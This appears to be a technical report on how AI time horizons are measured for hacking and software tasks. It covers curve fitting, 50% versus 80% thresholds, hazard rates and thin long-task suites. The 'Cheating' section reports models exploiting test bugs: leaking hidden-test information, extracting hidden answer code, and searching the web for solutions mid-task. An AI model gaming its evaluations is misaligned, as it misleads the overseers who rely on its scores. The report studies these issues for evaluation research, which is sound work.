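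Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, meaning the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is very expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible estimate of what an attacker would spend if any of several targets would do. It is less useful for a well-funded attacker who needs one particular break-in and would pay far more than the average for a success, or run many attempts in parallel so that only one has to work.

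### Solutions from memory and from the web

All of this assumes that a model that solves a task could have done so without having seen the solution. That may not be true of public puzzles, because players often publish write-ups that explain step by step how they found the flag. Peters thinks it nearly certain that many of his tasks were in the models' training data. He cites analyses in which such contamination inflated benchmark scores by up to 14 percentage points on some tasks and not at all on others. On the curve assumed above, in which the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, adding 14 points to a 50% success rate would nearly double a model's horizon.

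Contamination could also make progress look faster than it is, because a model trained in 2026 could have seen more write-ups than one trained in 2022. Lyptus reused public datasets, so the same risk applies to its trend. AISI's budget experiments with Irregular used private tasks, so the models are much less likely to have seen solutions.

Peters several times caught models searching the web for write-ups in the middle of a task, and he then restricted the sandbox's network access. This stops the copying, but a model without a network connection has to work from memory. Human competitors can look up manuals and old research papers during the event, when write-ups for its puzzles don't exist yet, so their times include the help of a search engine.

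### Cheating

Models can also cheat, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The clearest measurement of how cheating affects a time horizon comes from software tasks, not hacking. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard scaffold. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

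METR calculated the 50% horizon three times, with a different rule for the cheating attempts each time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

For the same model and the same runs, the longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be false, while counting it as success gives the model credit for exploiting a flaw in the test. The model cheated on so many of the informative long tasks that leaving those attempts out left METR with no data for several of them. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

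METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI shared that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks. It also believes the wording of the tasks and the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. Two groups could therefore run the same model on the same tasks and get different horizons because one wrote clearer rules.

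Cheating is harder to define in a hacking test, because breaking into things is the skill being tested. Suppose a model finds the flag in a file that the evaluators left readable by mistake. It has skipped the puzzle, but a real intruder would also notice a carelessly protected file. The scoring checks only whether the flag is correct, so the model gets credit for a six-hour task after perhaps a minute's work. Someone has to read the logs to catch this, and Peters included log review in his plan for the follow-up study.

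## Fitting success against human time

After the runs, researchers have a human time and a success rate for each task. A single length rarely separates the tasks a model can do from those it can't, because a model may solve a three-hour puzzle and fail a twenty-minute one. Kwa and colleagues therefore read the horizon off a fitted curve.

### The formula

In their model, the probability p that an AI agent completes a task is

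p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Researchers already know t, and they fit h and β separately for each agent. When a task is as long as the horizon, t/h equals 1 and the formula gives one half, whatever the slope.

The formula is easier to read when rearranged in terms of odds, the number of successes per failure. The odds of success equal (h/t)^β, so doubling the length of a task halves the odds if β is 1 and cuts them to a quarter if β is 2. With a β of 2, the model solves nearly everything well below its horizon and almost nothing well above it. With a β of 0.5, doubling the length lowers the odds by only about 30%, so the model has both successes and failures over a very wide range of task lengths.

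Time enters the formula as a logarithm, so only the ratio of t to h matters. Going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. On a linear scale, the difference between a two-second task and a one-minute task would be negligible next to an eight-hour task, although that difference separates GPT-2 from its successors. The data also support using the logarithm. Kwa and colleagues found that average success across all their models fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of human time, which accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks.

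### A worked example

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. With times in minutes, that gives two equations:

(h/30)^β = 4

(h/480)^β = 1/4

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels h and leaves 16^β = 16, so β is 1. The first equation then becomes h/30 = 4, so h is 120 minutes, or two hours. These values also satisfy the second equation, since 120/480 is a quarter.

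The fitted curve predicts success rates at task lengths nobody tested. At one hour the predicted odds of success are 2 to 1, or 67%. At four hours they are 1 to 2, or 33%, and at 24 hours the predicted success rate is about 8%.

The model's success rate on long tasks affects the horizon as much as its success rate on short ones. If the model had dropped to 20% at two hours instead of eight, with the same success rate on half-hour tasks, the same calculation would give a slope of 2 and a horizon of one hour, half the original horizon.

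### Finding the slope and the horizon

Real results never lie exactly on such a curve, so researchers look for the h and β that make the observed results most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. For each task, the computer compares the model's actual success rate S with the probability p that a candidate curve predicts, and calculates

w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

where w is a weight. It adds up these values over all tasks and adjusts h and β until the total is as high as possible.

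The logarithms heavily penalize confident predictions that turn out wrong. Suppose a model passes nine of ten attempts at some very easy tasks. A curve that predicted 90% success scores −3.3, and a curve that predicted 99.9% scores −6.9. A single failure on an easy task can therefore make the whole curve shallower and change where it crosses 50%.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's data to show success on every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the fitted curve became steeper. The change made a substantial difference only for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the upper limit of METR's task suite.

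Failures on longer tasks can also distort the fit. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 59-minute horizon even though it succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long. It solved no tasks between two and four hours long, and fitting those failures pulled the curve below the model's actual results on shorter tasks.

Researchers first have to score each attempt as a pass or a fail. Some of METR's tasks have a continuous score, such as how well a trained model performs, so METR sets a pass threshold based on what people achieved. When Kwa and colleagues used the raw scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours. Capture-the-flag challenges don't need a threshold because a flag is either right or wrong.

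The weights reduce the influence of tasks that resemble each other. METR's current suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, where a family might contain several crosswords of different sizes. A model that can do one crossword can probably do the next, so ten crosswords provide less evidence than ten unrelated tasks. METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four single tasks. Dropping the weights changed METR's horizons by less than 10%.

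Weighting could matter more for hacking, because the datasets are unequal in size. In Peters's first study, one set of short commands has 200 tasks and Cybench has 40, so without weights the commands have five times as much influence as Cybench. Treating each dataset as one family would reduce that to a little over twice. Peters doesn't mention any weights.

### METR's correction of March 2026

Maximum likelihood gives no finite β if, for example, a model solves every task under an hour and fails every task over an hour, because a steeper curve always fits better. A common remedy is regularisation, a penalty that keeps parameters away from extreme values. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code multiplied the total described above by a constant C, subtracted β², and maximised the result. With C set to 10, the penalty made every curve shallower than the data justified.

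A shallower curve lengthens some horizons and shortens others. Suppose a strong model's results fix its success rate at 80% for two-hour tasks, and the suite has few longer tasks. With a slope of 1, the curve crosses 50% at eight hours. With a slope of 0.9, it crosses at about nine hours and 20 minutes. The penalty has lengthened the horizon by a sixth, with no change in which tasks the model solved.

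For a weak model, a flatter curve instead lowers the horizon. If the data fix its success rate at 20% for two-minute tasks, its horizon is 30 seconds with a slope of 1 and about 26 seconds with a slope of 0.9. A model whose horizon is near the middle of the suite's task times has many results on both sides of it, so flattening the curve changes the horizon little.

METR fixed the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, more than those of earlier models. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few close to that length, so there was little data to constrain the right-hand side of the newest models' curves. METR had added Opus 4.6 to its results page 11 days before the fix.

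Kwa and colleagues checked for this kind of problem in 2025 by varying the strength of the penalty and the weighting, and found that the trend in horizons hardly changed. But the best model at that time had a horizon of 110 minutes, far below the suite's longest tasks, which took up to 30 hours. The check was sound for the trend they had then and stopped being a good guide once models improved.

The penalty also made progress look slightly faster than it was, because it lowered the earliest horizons and raised the latest. For a model whose horizon fell by 20%, the correction is about a third of a doubling.

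METR concluded that it had no good reason to push slopes toward zero, though pushing them toward the average slope could make sense. In a test of predictions on task families left out of the fit, the version with one slope for all models did best. Estimating a separate slope β for each model seems to add more noise than information.

### Item response theory

The formula is adapted from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers and to estimate how hard each question is. In the theory's common two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer depends on a × (θ − b), where θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. All three are estimated together from the answers alone, with questions rated hard if most students fail them and students rated able if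 they pass hard questions.

Kwa and colleagues replace the learned difficulty b with the logarithm of the human time. The ability θ then becomes the logarithm of the horizon, so ability can be read in minutes or hours instead of on an abstract scale. They also fit a slope for each agent instead of each task. Peters describes his analysis as a two-parameter item response model with human time as the difficulty. When comparing the two write-ups, note that β in his formula stands for difficulty, not slope.

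With 170 tasks and 16 models, the horizon method needs 32 parameters, while item response theory would need more than 350. The horizon method also fits each model separately, so adding a new model never changes the horizon of an old one. In item response theory, new results can change the estimated difficulty of every task, and therefore every model's score.

The drawback is that the horizon method can't use the models' own results to work out which tasks are hard for them. Kwa and colleagues showed in an experiment how far a task's difficulty for a model can differ from the time it takes people. They took a task in which o1, an OpenAI model, had to find a fact in a folder of documents, and made a second version with meaningless file and folder names. People took 53 minutes on the scrambled version, compared with 24 minutes on the original, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the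 original, o1 often searched for the report by the name in the instructions, failed to find it because the actual name was slightly different, and guessed. In the scrambled version, it had no name to search for, so it looked more widely.

The horizon method treats the scrambled version as a task twice as long, so o1's better results on it lengthen o1's horizon. An item response model would rate the scrambled version as the easier task. It would probably predict o1's results better, but it couldn't be used to estimate how long a task o1 can complete.

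### When human time is a poor guide

Mismatches like this are common. After subtracting what each model's curve predicted, Kwa and colleagues still found an average correlation of 0.38 between different models' results. So some tasks are easier or harder for AI models in general than their human times suggest. AISI says that in hacking, too, models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

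Peters suggests two reasons why a hacking task might be harder for a model than its length implies. Models often have to explore for a long time with little feedback, and one wrong step can ruin an attack without any sign of what went wrong. Programmers, by contrast, usually get an error message when they make a mistake.

If human time predicts success poorly, the slope is shallow and the horizon is less certain. Near the 50% point, raising the model's success rate by five percentage points lengthens the horizon by about 22% with a slope of 1 and by about 49% with a slope of 0.5. If the slope β is zero, success doesn't depend on human time and the model has no horizon. A shallow slope also makes the horizon depend more on which tasks happen to be in the suite, and makes it less useful for predicting whether the model can do a particular task.

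Random errors in the human times can also distort the fit, even if they are as often too high as too low. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many overestimates, which inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

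To estimate how much errors in the human times lengthen the horizons, METR added further random errors to those times, refitted the curves and extrapolated back to a version with no errors. This suggested that frontier models' 50% horizons might be about 30% too long, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. The human times in the hacking studies are probably at least as noisy, since those studies rely more on estimates than METR does.

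Peters measures how well his curves fit using McFadden's pseudo-R², which compares each curve with a baseline that gives every task the same chance of success regardless of its length. A value of 0 means that human time does not improve the prediction, and a value near 1 means that the curve predicts almost every result with confidence. His curves scored between 0.25 and 0.40, which he says is generally considered a good fit.

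If a model solves half its tasks, the best prediction for each task without knowing the human times is 50%. For that model, a pseudo-R² of 0.25 means that the curve assigned the actual results an average probability (geometric mean) of about 59%, and a pseudo-R² of 0.40 means about 66%. Both are real improvements on 50%, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about any single task. A pseudo-R² of 0.25 to 0.40 doesn't mean that human time explains 25% to 40% of the results in the ordinary sense.

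Even a correct curve can have a low pseudo-R², because it gives only probabilities and single attempts vary around them. For a correct curve with the two-hour horizon and slope of 1 from the worked example, and tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to a day, the expected pseudo-R² would be about 0.39. Peters's values are therefore close to what a correct model with a moderate slope would produce. His fits also aren't necessarily worse than METR's, because METR's figure of about 80% comes from averages over many models and attempts, which vary less than single attempts.

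A more serious concern is that much of the fit may come from the contrast between his short commands, which make up about two thirds of the tasks, and the competition puzzles. A curve that captured only that models do well on commands and badly on puzzles would beat the simple prediction, even if human time were a poor predictor of which puzzles a model could solve. He also assumed scores of zero for GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the puzzles, which adds to the contrast. Fitting the competition puzzles alone would better test whether human time predicts success at hacking.

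### What the hacking studies leave unstated

None of the hacking studies documents its fit as fully as METR does. Petrov and Volkov refer to Kwa and colleagues for the method but don't give a slope, weights or a penalty. Peters gives his formula, the number of attempts and the fit quality. He also published his code, so others can check his remaining choices.

AISI's post of May 2026 gives no formula, weights or penalty either, but it describes how AISI calculates its uncertainty bands. AISI draws 1,000 new samples from its tasks and runs and looks at how much the horizon varies between them. METR's version first draws whole families of tasks, then tasks within them, then attempts. AISI doesn't mention families. If its suite contains groups of similar tasks and its sampling ignores them, the bands are too narrow.

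The Decoder describes the Lyptus study as based on METR's method, and Peters, on Manifund, calls it an extension of that method. The study came out in the same spring as METR's correction, so it may have used METR's earlier settings, in which case it would have the same flaw. The best models in the study had horizons of about three hours, and its longest tasks take less than seven hours.

Peters's and Palisade's studies both came out before the correction. If Peters used METR's settings, the effect on his headline figure was probably small, because a six-minute horizon is well inside his range of task lengths, from seconds to 25 hours. The penalty would have shortened the horizons of his earliest models more, making the five-month doubling time a little too short. The uncertainty is greatest for AISI's newest models. They solve nearly all the longest tasks, so a penalty, if AISI used one,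 could largely determine their estimated horizons.

The missing slopes also make the studies harder to compare. Peters and Lyptus report 50% horizons, while AISI's latest figures are for 80% success. A reader could convert between the two levels with h and β for each model, but without β the conversion is a guess. The 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon if β is 1, and 16 times if β is 0.5.

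## Choosing between 50 and 80 percent success

An 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, here written h50. The odds of success on a task of length t are (h50/t)^β, and a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon h80 satisfies

(h50/h80)^β = 4

which gives

h80 = h50 × 4^(−1/β)

If the 50% horizon is three hours, the 80% horizon is 90 minutes with a slope of 2, 45 minutes with a slope of 1, and about 18 minutes with a slope of 0.6. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have 80% horizons that differ by a factor of five.

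In METR's original software data, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. The gap is much wider for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimates its 50% horizon at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

A few failures on easy tasks account for much of that gap. When METR removed those failures from the data, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, which brings the ratio back to about four. So a wide gap between the two horizons may mean that a model is unreliable on moderately long tasks, or only that it failed a few very short ones.

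### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler explanation of the gap in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He borrowed the hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Here the hazard rate is the chance that an agent goes wrong in the next minute of a task, given that it hasn't gone wrong yet. The minutes refer to the time a person would need to do the work.

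If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's success rate halves each time the task gets longer by the 50% horizon, h50, so h50 is the agent's half-life. The success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h50), and the 80% horizon is always 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR measured 15 minutes.

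The model makes intuitive sense if a long task is a series of subtasks and the agent has to get every one right. The chances of success on each subtask multiply, so doubling the task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday has a 25% chance of finishing both. The model needs only one parameter per agent, while the logistic curve needs two, and Ord thought it fitted METR's data about as well.

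A constant hazard rate fitted people less well. METR's human participants succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% success at 12 hours under a constant rate. They actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI models at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the data mixed people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

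Hamilton (2026) then re-analyzed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate rise or fall as a task goes on. Its shape parameter κ equals 1 if the hazard rate is constant and is below 1 if it falls. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The hypothesis had overestimated agents' success rates on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and underestimated them on longer ones.

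The table shows what each curve implies for a model with a 50% horizon of three hours. It includes the 20% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds one time in five.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 20% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, slope 2 | 90 minutes | 6 hours |
| Logistic, slope 1 | 45 minutes | 12 hours |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 18 minutes | 30 hours |
| Constant hazard | 58 minutes | 7 hours |
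| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 27 minutes | 12 hours |

In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and the logistic curve for another seven, so the comparison doesn't show which of these two-parameter curves is right. The two curves differ most at very high success rates, where Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one.

### Whether the risk really falls during a task

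A hazard rate that falls across the whole suite doesn't mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through any one task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half, with a constant hazard rate in each group. It would succeed on about 73% of 30-minute tasks overall. If it kept failing at that rate, it would succeed on 8% of four-hour tasks. Instead it would succeed on about 36%, because nearly all its successes at that length would come from the easier group, so the combined hazard rate falls even though neither group's does.

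Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can produce any logistic horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less. Tasks with rising hazard rates can produce the same curve. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right, since even a perfectly measured curve would fit all of them.

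Zhao argues that repeated runs of the same task carry some information, because they show how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. In METR's public data, this method found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model, and it suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models in the older release. But the method relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, such as that the spread of task difficulty is the same at every length. In the newer release, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and that Zhao then checked it, so the newer results deserve some caution, but the point about mixtures is a long-established result in survival analysis.

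Ord's original hypothesis could therefore still be true of individual tasks. But his retraction still holds for predicting how often an agent will succeed on a task picked at random, because the curve for the whole suite doesn't follow a constant hazard rate. No theory of how agents fail yet gives a fixed ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons, so evaluators have to measure it.

### Why 50% is easier to measure

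The 50% point lies on the steepest part of the curve, where a small error in the success rate changes the horizon least. With a slope of 1, an error of five percentage points moves the 80% horizon by about 42%, almost twice as much as it moves the 50% horizon. Success rates near 80% vary slightly less by chance than those near 50%, but not enough to make up the difference.

The 80% horizon also depends more on the choice of curve than the 50% horizon does. When METR fitted several reasonable alternatives to Opus 4.6's results, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. METR also roughly estimates that correcting random errors in the human times would raise 80% horizons by about 20%, with anything from zero to 50% possible.

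A model's 80% horizon can even get shorter when the model improves, because the logistic curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately (METR, *Time horizon limitations*, 2026). Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If a new version succeeds on 50% of the eight-hour tasks and does as well as before on the others, the 50% horizon of the best-fitting curve rises to about five hours, but its 80% horizon falls to about 16 minutes.

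Researchers also disagree somewhat about what an 80% horizon means when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates the "typical" horizon, for a task of average difficulty for its length, from the "marginal" horizon, for a task picked at random. In his model the two are equal at 50%, but at 80% the marginal horizon is much shorter, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimated a typical horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of under one minute, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

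The marginal horizon is more useful, since a user doesn't know in advance whether a task is unusually hard for its length. Moss first thought that METR computed something close to the typical horizon, but changed his mind after a METR researcher explained in the comments that the fit includes all tasks of a given length. A statistician who works with METR also modeled the marginal horizon. Moss's 80% horizons for recent models were far below METR's, but the statistician's were about twice METR's. The statistician thought the difference might come from tasks whose human times are only estimates, which make difficulty seem to vary more. If so, an 80% horizon is especially unreliable for hacking tasks, where most of the human times are estimates.

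The 50% horizon is still imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. But it is also the easiest figure to compare, because most published horizons use 50%.

### Why evaluators also report 80%

A tool that fails half the time is of limited use for most purposes unless its work is quick to check. An 80% horizon is closer to the length of task someone could hand over with reasonable confidence, although METR notes that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more.

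Evaluators can't measure success rates as high as 99% with their current task suites. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. An 80% threshold is a compromise between the reliability users need and what a few hundred tasks can measure.

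The 80% horizon also stays within the range of a task suite for longer as models improve. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours falls where METR has few tasks, while its 80% horizon falls among tasks of about an hour. The same limit applies to hacking, where AISI's longest task takes 12 hours. With a slope of 1, a model's 50% horizon would reach 12 hours when its 80% horizon was three hours.

This advantage is smaller than it looks because the 80% horizon depends on the slope of the fitted curve, so if a model solves all the longest tasks, as Claude Mythos Preview did in AISI's suite, both horizons become uncertain.

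### The thresholds in the hacking studies

Palisade, Peters and Lyptus all reported 50% horizons. AISI used 50% in its December 2025 report and 80% in its May 2026 post, and the post doesn't explain the change. Because the slopes are unpublished, an 80% horizon could correspond to a wide range of 50% horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes would correspond to a 50% horizon of 32 minutes with a slope of 2, about an hour with a slope of 1, and more than two and a half hours with a slope of 0.6. The longest of these would be close to the Lyptus result for models released months later, and the shortest would be far below it.

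The choice matters much less for the rate of progress. If the slope of the success curve stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months at both thresholds, which suggests that the slopes for hacking had not changed much up to then. AISI's faster estimate from February 2026 is for the 80% horizon only. If newer models have flatter curves, as Opus 4.6 seems to have on software tasks, the two horizons could grow at different rates.

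### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can retry may be able to use a model that succeeds less than half the time. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A model with a three-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 1 has a 20% success rate on tasks that take a person 12 hours. Ten attempts could therefore make the model fairly dependable on tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon.

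An attacker can easily retry when they can work out of sight and tell at once whether an attempt succeeded. Someone looking for a way to exploit a program can usually run a copy on their own computer and try as often as they like. AISI paid an average of roughly $10 per attempt in its experiments with large token budgets, so ten tries at that price would cost about $100.

However, the attempts are rarely independent. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets. In METR's results, GPT-5 never solved a third of the tasks near its horizon, so even unlimited attempts would raise its success rate on those tasks only from about half to two thirds.

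An attacker who doesn't care which network they break into can try other networks instead of retrying the same one. If the model can always break into a fifth of networks and never into the others, attacking ten unrelated networks gives an 89% chance of getting into at least one. The chance is lower if the networks run the same software or use the same security company, because one strong defence would then protect several of them.

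Failure does more harm to an attacker on a live network that someone is watching, because a clumsy attempt might set off an alarm and lead the defenders to close the hole or lock the intruder out. Suppose each failed attempt has a 30% chance of ending the attack. With a 20% chance of success per attempt, the chance of ever getting in falls from 89% to about 45%, however many attempts the attacker planned. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would still get in about 93% of the time. The 80% horizon is therefore a better guide to attacks that must avoid detection, and the 50% horizon probably understates what a patient attacker can do offline.

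In AISI's latest tests on simulated networks, Claude Mythos Preview took over the network in "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts at "The Last Ones". At 30% per attempt, three independent tries would give a 66% chance of at least one success, but the networks were undefended, so failed attempts couldn't alert anyone. AISI says it is adding active defences to its evaluations.

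### Chains of steps

Most real attacks need several steps to succeed in a row, so a high success rate on each step matters much more. A model with an 80% chance of completing each of eight independent steps completes all eight only 17% of the time (0.8^8). To complete all eight half the time, it would need a success rate of about 92% per step. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes therefore doesn't mean that a model can carry out an attack made of eight 16-minute steps with close to 80% reliability.

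This calculation is the same as Ord's constant-hazard model, in which a single task of 128 minutes would also have a 17% success rate. A logistic curve with a slope of 1 gives 33% for the same task. Short tests alone can't show which figure is closer, which matters when someone uses them to infer the success rate of a long attack.

Correlation between failures helps here, although it made retries less useful. If the model fails on some networks because of a defence that affects every step, its failures are concentrated on those networks and it has few failures on the others. In the extreme case, it would complete all eight steps on 80% of networks and none on the rest.

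An agent can also retry steps within the chain. If it notices failed steps and gets up to three independent tries at each, its success rate per step rises from 80% to 99.2%, and its chance of completing all eight rises from 17% to 94%. If a model had only one try at each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", and the steps were independent, it would need a success rate of about 98% per step to finish six runs in ten. Claude Mythos Preview may have been far less reliable than that on its first try at each step, since an agent in an undefended network can keep trying until it runs out of tokens.

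## When there are too few long tasks

Only six tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite take a skilled person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview never failed any of them, and GPT-5.5 failed one, and only under the token cap. Estimating where success drops to 50% or 80% requires failures on long tasks, and these two models had almost none. AISI still published estimates for both, but says the upper error bars are large and its tasks aren't long enough to show how sharply the models' reliability would drop on longer ones.

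### How one task changes the answer

The time horizon estimate becomes unreliable when a suite has too few long tasks. Suppose a suite contains only 30-minute tasks, of which a model solves 80%, and six eight-hour tasks. The success rates at those two lengths determine the logistic curve, so the estimate depends heavily on the results of just six tasks.

| Eight-hour tasks solved | Slope | 50% horizon |
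|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 1.08 | 1.8 hours |
| 2 of 6 | 0.75 | 3.2 hours |
| 3 of 6 | 0.5 | 8 hours |
| 4 of 6 | 0.25 | 128 hours |
| 5 of 6 | below zero | none |

Task length doubles four times between 30 minutes and eight hours. If the model solves three of the six long tasks, its odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to even over that range, so the curve crosses 50% at exactly eight hours. If it solves four, the odds fall only to 2 to 1. At that rate they become even after another four doublings, which puts the horizon at 128 hours, more than three working weeks. One more solved task multiplies the horizon by 16, and the suite has no tasks between eight and 128 hours to check the result against.

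If the model solves five, it does slightly better on the eight-hour tasks than on the 30-minute ones, so the fitted curve rises with task length. The curve equals 50% only at a task length well under a millisecond.

AISI's reported 80% horizons can still be estimated at slightly higher success rates on the long tasks. If the model succeeds on 95% of 30-minute tasks, its 80% horizon is 3.4 hours when it solves four of the six long tasks and 12.7 hours when it solves five. When it solves all six, there is no horizon to report. AISI's real suite also has tasks between these lengths, which make the middle of the curve more stable, but they can't show where success falls off beyond 12 hours.

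A perfect record on six tasks is also weak evidence that a model's 80% horizon is at least eight hours. Suppose a model can solve 61% of all possible eight-hour hacking tasks, and AISI picked six at random. The model would solve all six about one time in 20, so a perfect record doesn't rule out a true success rate of 61% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the model's 80% horizon would be shorter than eight hours. Ruling out every rate below 80% with the same confidence would require a perfect record on 14 tasks.

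Running each task more often doesn't solve the problem, because repeated successes on one task are mostly evidence about that task, and AISI wants to know how the model would do on eight-hour tasks in general. When AISI compared open and closed models on 70 of its narrow tasks, for example, it gave each model five attempts per task. A model that succeeded on every attempt at six tasks would have 30 successes. If those were independent, they would rule out any success rate below about 90%, but successes on the same task aren't independent evidence about other tasks.

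### What resampling can't add

AISI calculates its error bars with a hierarchical bootstrap. It builds a new suite by picking tasks at random from the real one, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. For each task drawn, it also samples at random from the model's attempts. It then fits a curve to this new sample and records the horizon. AISI repeats this 1,000 times and shades the ranges on its graph that contain the middle 50% and the middle 95% of the horizons.

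If each sample has as many tasks as the original suite, any given task is missing from a little over a third of the samples. This matters a lot for GPT-5.5, because all its failures on the six longest tasks came from one of them. When that task is missing from a sample, GPT-5.5 has no failures on the longest tasks and its horizon rises sharply. In about a quarter of the samples, the task appears at least twice and lowers the horizon. The wide band for GPT-5.5 roughly shows how much its horizon depends on that one task.

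Claude Mythos Preview never failed any of the six longest tasks, so none of the 1,000 samples contains a failure at that length. The horizon still varies because the samples include different numbers of long tasks and of the model's failures on shorter tasks. But whenever a sample includes any of these six tasks, the model's success rate on them is 100%, while the calculation above allows for any rate down to 61%. The lower end of the band is therefore probably too high. The upper end depends on the shape of the fitted curve at lengths where AISI has no tasks.

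### METR's limit of 16 hours

METR had the same problem with software tasks. On 8 May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR reported a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" for the model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the true horizon could still be under 16 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Even a model that solved all five could have a true success rate of 55% on tasks of that length.

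METR had enlarged its suite only a few months earlier. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses METR's data, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. Many of the human times in the larger suite are weaker evidence because they are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the 228 tasks, METR couldn't get valid timings, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. In the original suite the share was about 12%. People fail long tasks more often than short ones, so the tasks that determine the newest horizons are probably the most likely to have estimated lengths.

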